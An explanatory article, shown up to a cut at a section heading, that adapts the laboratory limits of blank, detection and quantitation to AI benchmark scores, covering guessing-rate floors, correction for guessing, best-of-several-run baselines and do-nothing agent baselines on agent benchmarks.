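# Limits of blank, detection and quantitation for AI benchmark scores

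## The three laboratory limits and what a benchmark score is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The result is usually one percentage. Similarly, a clinical laboratory runs a blood sample through an instrument and reports a concentration. Both kinds of test can give a small positive result even when the ability or substance being measured is absent. Laboratories use three limits to interpret low results. The limit of blank (LoB) is the highest result that a sample containing none of the substance is likely to give. The limit of detection (LoD) is the smallest amount of the substance that a test reliably detects. The limit of quantitation (LoQ) is the smallest amount that the test measures accurately enough to use. AI benchmarks have no agreed counterpart to any of these limits.

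Even the best models often score low on new benchmarks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, published results on GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 26.2%. A score of 26.2% would be almost no evidence of ability on a multiple-choice test with four options, where random guessing averages 25%. On GDP.pdf it is good evidence, because the model writes its own answer and earns credit only if the answer satisfies every criterion that experts wrote for that task. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about thirteen each, and random text would practically never satisfy all the criteria for a task.

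### How a benchmark score arises

A benchmark score is based on a grader marking a model's attempts at items as successes or failures. An item is one question or task, and an attempt is one run of a model on one item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls these the task, trial and grader, and distinguishes graders that are programs, AI models and people. A program that runs software tests or compares strings of text is cheap and consistent, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. An AI grader handles free text better but may mark the same answer differently if it grades it twice. Human experts are the usual standard for checking both, but they are slow and expensive.

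According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts each of the 100 GDP.pdf tasks five times, and its score is the number of successes divided by 500. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded 131 times, and one more success would have added 0.2 percentage points. Other benchmarks have larger steps. For example, the hard subset of CritPt v2, a science benchmark, has 40 items with five attempts each, so one more success adds 0.5 percentage points.

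An average of this kind doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. One model could reach 131 successes by solving 26 tasks on all five attempts and one more task once. Another could get the same score with a 26.2% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Two other measures distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k attempts. The first model has a pass@5 of 27% and a pass^5 of 26%. The second would average about 78% on pass@5 and about 0.1% on pass^5.

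The grader's rule affects a score as much as the counting does. GDP.pdf gives no credit for an answer that meets twelve criteria out of thirteen. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all thirteen about 25% of the time (0.9¹³), which is close to what Claude Fable 5.1 scored. Real criteria are unlikely to be independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a quite competent model can get a low score.

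Graders and items also contain mistakes. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it. The grader checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail. On a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader counted it as a failure.

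Finally, a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Greg Kamradt reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the foundation's standard harness. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, about 37 points higher.

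### The signal from an empty sample

Chemists had to interpret small positive readings long before AI benchmarks existed. The substance a test measures is called the analyte, and a blank is a sample without it. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, note that a blank can produce a signal consistent with a low concentration of the analyte. Instruments have electronic noise, reagents react slightly with substances other than the analyte, and radiation detectors pick up natural background radiation even with no source present.

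In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST), compared eight published definitions of "detection limit". According to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history of Currie's paper, he applied each definition to the same simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source with a detector that registers 10% of the decays and a background of 20 counts per minute. The largest resulting detection limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. Chemists had also been using the same terms for the smallest amount that a test can detect and the smallest amount that it can measure, which are very different quantities.

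Currie replaced this with three levels:

- The critical level is the signal above which an analyst may declare the substance detected.
- The detection limit is the true signal that an analyst can expect, before making the measurement, to lead to such a declaration.
- The determination limit is the signal above which a measurement has a stated relative uncertainty, 10% in Currie's working version.

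The critical level is a rule for judging a result already obtained, while the detection and quantitation limits describe the test itself. All three depend on the standard deviation (SD) of the blank, which measures how widely repeated results from an empty sample scatter around their average. If the analyst knows the average background well, if the scatter stays constant, and if the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 5%, the three levels lie 1.64, 3.29 and 10 SDs above the background.

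In Currie's counting example, a background of 20 counts a minute gives 200 counts in ten minutes with no source present. For random counts, the SD is the square root of the average, here about 14. The critical level is about 23 counts above background, and the source has to add just under 50 for the analyst to detect it reliably. A source that adds 23 counts on average will go unnoticed about half the time.

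Those multiples assume the analyst already knows the background. If the analyst has to measure it in a separate run and subtract it, the result includes the noise of both runs, so its SD grows by a factor of the square root of 2 and the multiples become 2.33, 4.65 and 14.1. The same distinction applies to benchmarks, where the floor (a blank's average score) may come from an exact calculation or a separate, noisy run.

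International standards adopted Currie's ideas, but the vocabulary never fully settled. ASTM, a standards organisation, describes the detection limit as still controversial half a century later, with many formulations and abbreviations. Clinical laboratories now call Currie's three levels the LoB, the LoD and the LoQ.

### Where 1.645 comes from

Armbruster and Pry give the first two limits as formulas:

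LoB = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × SD of a low-level sample

A low-level sample contains a small amount of the analyte. The number 1.645 follows from a decision about errors. An analyst can report the analyte as present when it is absent (a false positive) or as absent when it is present (a false negative). By convention, the analyst accepts each error 5% of the time.

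Start with the blanks. If their results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 95% of them lie below the point 1.645 SDs above the mean and 5% lie above it. Putting the threshold at that point gives a false positive rate of 5%, and that is the LoB. (The more familiar 1.96 leaves out 5% split between both tails. Here only high results can mislead, so the whole 5% goes in the upper tail.)

Now take a sample with a true level L, whose results scatter around L. The analyst wants only 5% of those results to fall below the LoB. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 SDs below the mean, so the condition is

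L − 1.645 × SD of the low-level sample = LoB

and adding the second term to both sides gives the formula for the LoD. When blanks and low-level samples scatter equally, the LoD lies 3.29 SDs above the average blank, which is Currie's figure again.

The formulas also work with false positive rates other than 5%. A laboratory that wanted a rate of 1% would put 2.326 in the first formula, and its LoD would also rise because a true low-level sample would have to exceed a higher threshold. The rate applies to each result separately, so at 5% the chance that at least one of twenty independent blanks exceeds the LoB is 64%.

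### A limit that depends on the user

The LoQ is the lowest level at which the test meets an accuracy goal. It has no set formula, because someone has to choose the goal based on what the result is for. A common choice is a ceiling on the coefficient of variation (CV), the SD of a result divided by its mean.

The standard example is the test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Patients with an overactive thyroid have very low TSH, so doctors needed a test that could distinguish them from healthy people at the low end of the scale. The level at which the CV was 20%, called "functional sensitivity", became the accepted lower limit for using a result. A stricter CV goal gives a higher limit. If the SD stays the same across the low range, the LoQ is five SDs for a goal of 20% and ten SDs for a goal of 10%.

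The CV measures only scatter. A test whose results are all 30% too high can have an excellent CV, so a full accuracy goal also limits bias, the difference between the average result and the true value. One common formula for total error adds the bias to twice the SD, and another takes the square root of the sum of their squares. With a bias of 5% and an SD of 6%, the total error is 17% by the first formula and 7.8% by the second. The test would fail a 15% goal by the first and meet it by the second, which is a good reason to state the goal and the formula beside any LoQ.

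By convention, the LoQ cannot be lower than the LoD, even when the accuracy goal is loose enough to allow it. A laboratory should not report the amount of a substance if it cannot reliably tell whether the substance is present.

### The EP17 procedure

How the data for these formulas are collected matters for benchmarks too. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes the reference procedure as EP17. The second edition, *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues, 2012), describes several methods. The "classical" method is the closest to the formulas above.

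A manufacturer using it tests at least four different blank samples and four different low-level samples, on at least three days, with at least two reagent lots (production batches of the test's chemicals). For each lot, the manufacturer collects at least 60 results from the blanks and 60 from the low-level samples. The minimum of four samples, three days and two repeats gives only 24 results of each type per lot, so the manufacturer has to add samples, days or repeats to reach 60.

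Manufacturers test several samples and reagent lots because running one blank 60 times would miss two sources of variation. Serum from different people contains different mixtures of other substances, some of which affect the signal. A reagent lot can also shift every result in the same direction, which repeated tests within that lot would not reveal. With two or three lots, the manufacturer calculates the limits for each lot and reports the highest value of each limit. With four or more, the manufacturer pools the results.

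A proper blank can be hard to obtain. For a drug test, serum from people who have not taken the drug will do. Everyone has some estradiol or TSH, so for a hormone test the laboratory may have to strip the hormone out of real serum with antibodies or charcoal. Pierson-Perry and colleagues warn that stripping can alter other constituents of the serum that the test depends on.

The usual formula for the LoB often fails in practice because many instruments turn negative results into zeros, so the blank results pile up at zero instead of forming a bell curve. In that case, the LoB can be found by ranking the blank results from lowest to highest and taking the 95th percentile. Its position in the ranking is 0.5 plus 0.95 times the number of results. With 60 results, the position is 57.5, so the LoB is halfway between the 57th and 58th results.

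Blank results piled up at zero in a study by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020). *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain* reported tests of a method for measuring a protein that damaged nerve cells release. Of the 60 blank results, 26 were slightly negative and the other 34 were 0.00 femtograms per millilitre (fg/mL). In ascending order, the 57th and 58th results were both zero, so the LoB was zero. This resembles Currie's case of a background of exactly zero, where any count is evidence of a signal.

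For the LoD, the manufacturer calculates the SD within each low-level sample and pools these SDs, so that real differences between the samples do not count as noise. This works only if results vary by a similar amount within each sample. The multiplier also rises from 1.645 to 1.653 for 60 results from five samples, because an SD estimated from limited data tends to be slightly too small.

Under CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide*, a laboratory that buys the finished test can check the manufacturer's LoB with only 20 blank results from at least two samples over at least three days.

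### Estradiol, step by step

In an appendix, Pierson-Perry and colleagues work through a test for estradiol, a sex hormone. The team used one instrument and two reagent lots. With each lot, they measured five blank samples and five low-level samples four times a day for three days, which gave 60 blank results and 60 low-level results per lot. The blanks were patients' serum from which antibodies had removed the estradiol. In a preliminary run of 20 measurements on one zero sample, the highest result was 7 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL), so the team chose low-level samples between 7 and 35 pg/mL, one to five times that figure.

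The blanks did not read zero. They averaged 3.15 pg/mL with lot 1 and 3.90 with lot 2, and one reached 11.5. Ranking the 60 results for each lot gave this:

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 57th blank result (pg/mL) | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 58th blank result (pg/mL) | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| LoB for the lot (pg/mL) | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Pooled SD of low-level samples (pg/mL) | 3.11 | 2.69 |
| LoD, using the higher LoB (pg/mL) | 14.5 | 13.8 |

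The test's LoB is the higher of the two, 9.4 pg/mL. Three of the 60 blanks in lot 2 (5%) exceeded it. The test's LoD is also the higher figure, which comes from lot 1 and is 9.4 + 1.653 × 3.11, or 14.5 pg/mL. The blanks looked close to normally distributed, so the team also tried the ordinary formula, which gave an LoB of 8.8 pg/mL, slightly lower than the ranking did.

A patient whose true estradiol level is 11 pg/mL is above the LoB of 9.4 and below the LoD of 14.5. With an SD of 3.11, about 30% of this patient's results would fall below 9.4, and the laboratory would report that it had not detected the hormone. At a true level of 14.5, the share drops to 5%. A result below the LoB is therefore weak evidence that a patient has no estradiol.

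The appendix does not calculate an LoQ, but the same data allow a rough estimate. If the SD stays at 3.11 pg/mL, the LoQ is about 16 pg/mL for a CV goal of 20%, just above the LoD, and about 31 pg/mL for a goal of 10%.

### Why blanks alone cannot give a detection limit

For a long time, laboratories took a shortcut to the detection limit by measuring a blank about 20 times and adding two or three SDs to the mean. Two toxicologists, Needleman and Romberg, wrote that this practice "defines only the ability to measure nothing", as quoted by Armbruster and Pry.

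In the estradiol example, the blanks in lot 2 had a mean of 3.90 and an SD of 2.85, so the shortcut with two SDs gives a detection limit of 9.6 pg/mL, almost the same as the LoB. A patient with a true level of 9.6 would produce results below the LoB nearly half the time, which few people would call reliable detection. Adding more SDs does not fix the reasoning. If the laboratory also raises its threshold for declaring detection to the new figure, a sample exactly at that level still falls below it half the time.

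A false negative can happen only when the thing being measured is present, so blanks can show how often false positives occur but not how often false negatives do. *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) makes the same point in terms of hypothesis testing, stating that there is no detection limit without an alternative hypothesis.

Estimating the LoD from blanks alone assumes that low-level samples scatter as much as blanks do. This was roughly true in the estradiol study, but in the nerve-protein test the low-level samples scattered more than ten times as widely as the blanks. The mean plus three SDs of the 60 blank results that Liu and colleagues list is about 0.02 fg/mL, while the LoD they calculated using the low-level samples was 0.18 fg/mL, about nine times as high. Even that figure needs some care, because the low-level samples contained 1.0 fg/mL,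 more than five times the calculated LoD, and the scatter at 0.18 fg/mL may be different.

### Carrying the limits over to benchmarks

No published study appears to have applied all three limits to benchmark scores. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for judging the quality of medical data used in AI systems, includes the LoB, LoD and LoQ, but only in their ordinary laboratory sense. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) comes closer. It treats benchmark scores as measurements whose resolution almost nobody reports, and examines how large a difference between two systems must be to stand out from the noise, which is a different problem from telling one system apart from a blank.

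It does contain a result that a laboratory chemist would recognise. An AI model used as a grader may favour some systems over others, and the resulting error shrinks with more graders but not with more items. The grader is like a reagent lot. Testing a thousand more items with the same grader would not reduce the error, just as running a thousand more blanks from one lot would not. The harness on ARC-AGI-3 introduced the same kind of error, but a much larger one.

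Other parts of the analogy are weaker. The most serious gap is in the low-level samples that an LoD requires. A chemist can weigh out a substance and dilute it to a known level, but nobody can prepare a model with exactly 3% of an ability. A weaker model might serve as the sample, but its true level would usually be known only from a benchmark score, which is the quantity in question. The choice of blank is also uncertain. A program that guesses at random lacks the ability, but it may behave quite unlike a language model that lacks it. A capable model that never sees the question is more realistic but may not be blank, much as stripped serum may differ from a patient's. The pairings below are therefore a proposal, and no standards body has endorsed them.

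| In the laboratory | In a benchmark | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Analyte | The ability that the benchmark is meant to measure | **Doubtful:** an ability may not be one quantity, and it has no natural unit |
| Blank sample | A system without the ability, or a run without the question | **Doubtful:** the system may be unrealistic, and the model may not be blank |
| Low-level sample with a known content | A model with a small, known degree of the ability | **Doubtful:** nobody can prepare one to order |
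| One result | The score from one full run | Good, though the score averages over many different items |
| Reagent lot and instrument | Grader and harness | Good: each can shift all the results together |
| Accuracy goal for the LoQ | The precision that a user of the score needs | Good: the user has to choose it in both cases |

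## The case for calculating the floor from the guessing rate

The blank was one of the doubtful pairings between laboratories and benchmarks, because it is hard to find a realistic system that certainly lacks an ability. On a multiple-choice test, however, the blank can be a program that picks options at random. Nobody has to run it, because the probability of each possible score can be calculated. If every item has four options, the guessing rate g (the probability that an attempt succeeds by luck alone) is 1/4, so the floor is 25%, and the scatter around it depends only on the number of items.

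Calculating the floor avoids the noise that measured blanks add to the limits, as in Currie's case of a background known in advance. Two people will also calculate the same floor, but they may pick different models if they have to find one without the ability. The designers of a benchmark can do the calculation before they have written any items, when it is still easy to decide to write more.

### Limits from the binomial distribution

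The number of items that a random guesser gets right follows the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries with the same chance each time. With N items, the probability of exactly k correct answers is

P(k) = C(N, k) × gᵏ × (1 − g)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. Adding these probabilities from 0 up to c gives F(c), the probability of at most c correct answers. The LoB is the smallest c for which F(c) is at least 95%, divided by N. The LoD is the lowest true success rate at which a model gets more than c items right at least 95% of the time.

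GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 four-option items. A random guesser averages 49.5 correct answers, with an SD of 6.1. It gets 60 or more right 5.3% of the time, just over the 5% allowed, and 61 or more right 3.8% of the time. The LoB is therefore 60 correct answers, or 30.3%, and a model has to get at least 61 right to exceed it. A model with a true success rate of 36.1% does so 95% of the time, so the LoD is 36.1%. The ordinary laboratory formulas give nearly the same limits, 30.1% and 35.7%.

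Short tests have much higher limits:

| Four-option items | 30 | 198 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of a random guesser | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| LoB, in correct answers | 12 | 60 | 273 |
| LoB, as a score | 40.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| Share of random guessers above the LoB | 2.2% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| LoD, as a true success rate | 56.6% | 36.1% | 29.7% |

On 30 items, the laboratory formula would put the LoB at 38%, but scores can only change in steps of 3.3 points. A guesser gets 12 or more items right 5.07% of the time, slightly above the 5% target, so the LoB is 12 and only a score of 13 or more counts as detection. A model that truly succeeds on half of such items will often score below 13.

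The calculation also removes the need for a low-level sample, because the scatter of a weak model's score follows from its success rate. This assumes the same success rate on every item. A model that always answers 27 particular items correctly and guesses on the other 171 averages 35.2%, which is below the calculated LoD of 36.1%. It still exceeds the LoB 95% of the time, because the 27 known items add no scatter. If items are independent, uneven difficulty makes scores steadier for a given average, so the calculated LoD is slightly too high. Groups of items that a model tends to get right or wrong together, such as several questions about one passage, have the opposite effect.

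Other answer formats need their own guessing rates. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, has items with several fields. An item's guessing rate is the product of the rates for its fields: 1/2 for a yes-or-no field, 1/N for a choice among N, and 0 for free text and numbers. An item with one yes-or-no field and one four-way choice therefore has a guessing rate of 1/8. The zero for numbers is a simplification, since small whole numbers are not that hard to guess.

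Partial credit changes the scatter as well as the floor. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, some items consist of four true-or-false slots worth a quarter of a point each. A guesser averages 50% on these, as on two-option items. But 100 such items contain 400 separate guesses, so the LoB is 54%, compared with 58% for 100 ordinary two-option items. The guessing rate alone doesn't determine the LoB unless each item is graded as either right or wrong.

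### The correction for guessing

Schools faced the same problem when they adopted multiple-choice exams about a century ago. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 258 sources and found 21 ways to score such items. They trace the standard correction to a work by Holzinger in 1924. It takes the number of right answers, R, and subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong ones, W:

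corrected number = R − W/(C − 1)

where C is the number of options. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, works through a student who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a 50-item test with five options and leaves 13 blank. The formula treats the 12 wrong answers as four fifths of 15 blind guesses, of which the other 3 happened to be right. It therefore takes away 3 points and leaves 22.

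When a test-taker answers every item, as language models usually do, the formula simplifies. Let s be the raw score as a fraction. If the test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, then on average s = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

corrected score = (s − g)/(1 − g)

so the guessing rate becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. On the 198-item test the LoD of 36.1% corresponds to a corrected score of 15%. On the 30-item test the LoD is 42% after correction, so even a model that knew a third of the answers might go undetected.

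The correction leaves luck in the score. It stretches the scale and the scatter by the same factor, so on 198 four-option items the SD of a random guesser's score grows from 3.1 points to 4.1. The ranking also stays the same if all the items have the same number of options and every test-taker answers all of them. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in simulated exams with five options. It compared raw scores, corrected scores and a harsher rule that subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. With pass marks of 60%, 50% and 20% respectively, each equivalent to knowing half the answers, the three methods passed and failed exactly the same candidates.

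A bigger weakness is the assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". In one of Frary's examples, a student doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, so the corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, which is 11% of the maximum.

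A model with the same partial knowledge would average 66 correct answers on the 198-item test and would exceed the LoB in about 80% of runs. Partial knowledge is a problem for the corrected score, which assumes that every model either knows an answer or guesses. It doesn't affect the LoB, which requires only that the blank guesses evenly, as a random guesser does by definition. If the test is long enough, a corrected score of 11% is therefore good evidence of something beyond luck, but it doesn't mean that the model knows 11% of the answers.

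Whether ruling out an option counts as the ability being tested depends on how the model does it. Rejecting a drug because it would harm the patient takes medical knowledge, but rejecting an option because it is worded oddly does not. Some models beat chance without seeing the question.

Other scoring rules can measure partial knowledge directly. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested several on 31 language models with 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Under elimination scoring, a model lists the options it thinks are wrong and earns credit for each wrong option it removes, but gets nothing if it removes the right answer. Elimination scoring changed the ranking of models more than rewording the ordinary instructions did. Negative marking, in which a model may decline to answer and loses 1/(C − 1) points for a mistake, gave nearly the same ranking as raw accuracy. This follows from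 the algebra when models rarely decline, and the GPT models in the comparison rarely did.

### Benchmarks that rescale their scores

*Check The Scoreboard* reports that language-model benchmarks generally still use raw accuracy, and that the exceptions are often benchmarks or leaderboards that combine several kinds of item. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, corrected scores for guessing on its Open LLM Leaderboard. In an example from its *Scores Normalization*, a model scores 70% on a two-option task about murder mysteries and 60% on a three-option task about assigning people to teams. Both scores become 40 after correction, so the ten-point difference in raw scores came entirely from the number of options. For free-text tests, the leaderboard used a floor of 0 because a random answer would almost never be right.

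Several newer projects also report chance-adjusted scores, including *AusClinBench*, *FactoryBench* and *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art. The leaderboard of nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply, uses a combined score called CORE. According to the documentation page *core metric*, random guessing scores 0 on CORE and perfect performance scores 1.

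*MuseBench* corrects each item for guessing separately because its items have different numbers of options. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer on an item with C options loses 1/(C − 1) points, which is a full point with two options and a quarter of a point with five. Blind guesses therefore score zero on average, but a blind guess on a two-option item adds four times as much variance to the total as one on a five-option item.

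The assumed guessing rate can be wrong. Hugging Face assumed that every question in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, had ten options. A user pointed out that only 83% do, while the others have between three and nine (ekurtic, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*). Hugging Face agreed, but later closed the discussion for inactivity. The true guessing rate is between 10.2% and 14.0%, depending on how many options the remaining 17% of questions have. Errors of this size matter most on long tests. With 10,000 ten-option items, the LoB is half a point above the floor, so underestimating the guessing rate by one point would put the average random guesser above the LoB.

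*FactoryBench* guards against such errors by calculating the floor for each answer format and then running a simple baseline, not a language model, that should score about 0 after correction. The baseline scored +4.3% and −0.2% on the first two levels of the benchmark. On the third it scored +6.2%, and *FactoryBench* traced the excess to one question template that accepted too wide a margin of error. The calculated floor was close, but finding the grading mistake required running the baseline.

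### Choosing the best of several runs

Everything so far assumes one run per model, but developers often try many versions of a prompt and report the highest score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best score from t prompts should be compared with the best score from t random guessers.

Their baseline follows from F(k), the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best gets exactly k is therefore

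F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ

and multiplying this by k, adding up over all k and dividing by the number of items gives the expected best score. Take 100 two-option items and ten guessers. One guesser gets at most 57 right with a probability of 93.3%, but all ten do so only about half the time, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.50. The full sum gives an expected best score of 57.7%, which Yauney and Mimno report as 57.5%. The usual baseline would be 50%.

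This baseline is still an average, not an LoB, and the best of ten random guessers beats it about half the time. For one run on these items, the LoB is 58%. For the best of ten, F(c)¹⁰ must be at least 95%, which gives an LoB of 63%. On the 198-item test, choosing the best of ten runs raises the LoB from 30.3% to 33.3%, and on the 30-item test from 40% to 46.7%. Yauney and Mimno also give a formula for the probability that the best random guesser matches or beats a given score, which is more useful for deciding whether a model has an ability.

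To see how much this matters, they tested six small language models, compressed to make the tasks harder, on 16 tasks with at most 200 items each. They tried up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt and kept the best. Of 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples, 255 beat ordinary chance, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the score expected from the best random guesser. On a 100-item task about identifying films from emoji, only one of the six models beat the best random guesser's expected score. These models are far weaker than current ones, but a strong model can also score near the floor on a hard new benchmark.

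The idea doesn't seem to be widely used. *AusClinBench*, *MuseBench* and *FactoryBench* all correct for average chance instead. The calculation needs the number of prompts tried, which developers may not publish. The baseline can also be too strict, since it treats the runs as independent. Two similar prompts to one model will produce many of the same answers, so ten prompts may offer fewer than ten chances of a lucky score. When enough items are available, it is simpler to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The ordinary limits then apply to the second score.

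### Favoured positions and unreadable answers

A language model that doesn't know an answer may favor one position, such as option A, instead of guessing evenly. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, a review of research on exams, lists such "positional response tendencies" among the factors that weaken the mathematical model of guessing. If 69 of the 198 correct answers were in position C, a model that always answered C would score 34.8%, well above the LoB, without reading the questions.

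Even if a model favors certain letters, the test designers can fix its chance of guessing correctly by putting the correct option in a random position for each item. Any answer chosen without regard to the content then has exactly a one-in-four chance of being correct, so the binomial distribution holds for a model that always answers C just as it does for a random guesser. It is best to shuffle again for every run, because with a single fixed order a model that always picks C would repeat its lucky or unlucky score each time.

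Options can't be shuffled when each has a fixed meaning, as with yes and no. The floor should then reflect the best strategy that ignores the question. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) proves which strategy is best under a wide range of measures for tests with two classes in random order. For accuracy, the best strategy is to give every item the more common answer.

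The choice between these floors can greatly change a result. *Base model evaluation* (sampathchanda, 2025) reports that a small nanochat model got a rescaled score of −0.52 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. With a floor of 50%, this would mean a raw accuracy of 24%, which would be remarkably bad. But about 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", and with a floor of 62% the same score means a raw accuracy of 42%, which a model that leans towards "no" could easily get.

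Answer format can also push scores below chance. If the grader can't find an answer in a model's output, it usually marks the attempt wrong, whereas an idealised random guesser always gives a readable answer. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide to testing language models, warns that some models do terribly when evaluators ignore the input format the models expect or leave the models' reasoning in the text to be graded. Format may have lowered a score in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025). The multiple-choice questions had an average guessing rate of 28%, but Mathstral, a small mathematics model, scored 21.9%. The grader required an exact match to the number of the correct option. The paper doesn't explain the low score, and it's also possible that Mathstral had learned falsehoods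 that led it to particular wrong options.

Unreadable answers make false positives rarer and false negatives more common. Suppose the grader can't read 10% of the answers on the 198-item test. A random guesser then averages 22.5% and exceeds the LoB of 30.3% only about 0.4% of the time. But to exceed the LoB reliably, a model has to be right on 40.1% of its readable answers, up from 36.1%. The calculated LoB is still a safe threshold for declaring an ability present, but a score below it is even weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

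One remedy is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which always produces an answer. Open Evals notes that most models available only through a company's online interface do not return these probabilities. For those models, evaluators can report the share of unreadable answers separately, or replace each unreadable answer with a random option, which restores the calculated floor but adds some random variation to the score.

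Very low scores can help find such faults. On 198 four-option items, a random guesser gets 39 or fewer right (19.7%) slightly less than 5% of the time, so a score in that range is a good reason to read the model's outputs. Hugging Face's leaderboard hid these cases by setting every score below chance to 0. This also raised the floor, because below-chance scores no longer offset above-chance ones. A random guesser now averages about 1.6 points out of 100 on the 198-item test and about 4.2 on the 30-item test, instead of 0.

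## The case for measuring the floor with agents that do nothing

Running a simple baseline on FactoryBench exposed a grading mistake that calculating the floor had not revealed. An agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) doesn't choose among a fixed number of options, so unlike on FactoryBench, there is no guessing rate to calculate. It may cancel a booking, edit a file or search a database, in any order and any number of times. The grader then checks the result, and the benchmark's designers may not have foreseen everything that will pass. On this view, the only way to find the floor is to run agents that certainly lack the ability and see what they score. The simplest of these blanks stops immediately without doing anything.

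### How doing nothing can pass

τ-bench is a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop. In each task, the agent gets the company's rules, tools for reading and changing its database, and a customer played by a language model. The grader compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. In some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for a required piece of text.

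Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the rules and refuses. The correct final database is therefore identical to the starting one, and this task has no required text. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader marks the attempt as a success and cannot distinguish an agent that refused for the right reason from one that never read the request.

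Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, it scored 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%, and 6.0% on the retail tasks. An agent that acts can score lower than one that does nothing because it can make changes that the rules forbid.

The same team also tried an agent that sends the customer the whole database. Such a message will pass if the grader only checks whether it contains a required phrase. This agent scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

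τ-bench is not the only benchmark with this problem. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of tasks. Some WebArena questions have no answer, and the AI grader accepted an empty reply to them. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that nine had not published a score for any trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test of general assistants, whose developers had reported results for an ordinary search engine.

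### Fixed floors and random floors

A do-nothing agent passes the same items on every run, so its pass@k and pass^k are equal. On the airline tasks, both are 38% for every k. A random guesser passes different items on each run, so its pass@k would rise with k while its pass^k would fall. A few repeated runs of a blank are enough to show whether a benchmark's floor comes from the same items each time or from chance.

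The LoB differs too. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. Its score doesn't vary between runs, so its LoB equals its average, 38%. A random guesser with the same average would have an LoB of 25 tasks, or 50%. Choosing the best of several runs would raise the guesser's LoB further but wouldn't change the do-nothing agent's.

This makes a fixed floor precise, but only for those 50 tasks. If the designers wrote 50 more, the number whose correct outcome is an unchanged database could be quite different. Another reason for caution is that the data-flooding agent passes 20 of the 50 tasks, one more than the do-nothing agent. A tester who had set the LoB with the do-nothing agent alone would wrongly conclude that the data-flooding agent had some ability.

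### Repairs to τ-bench

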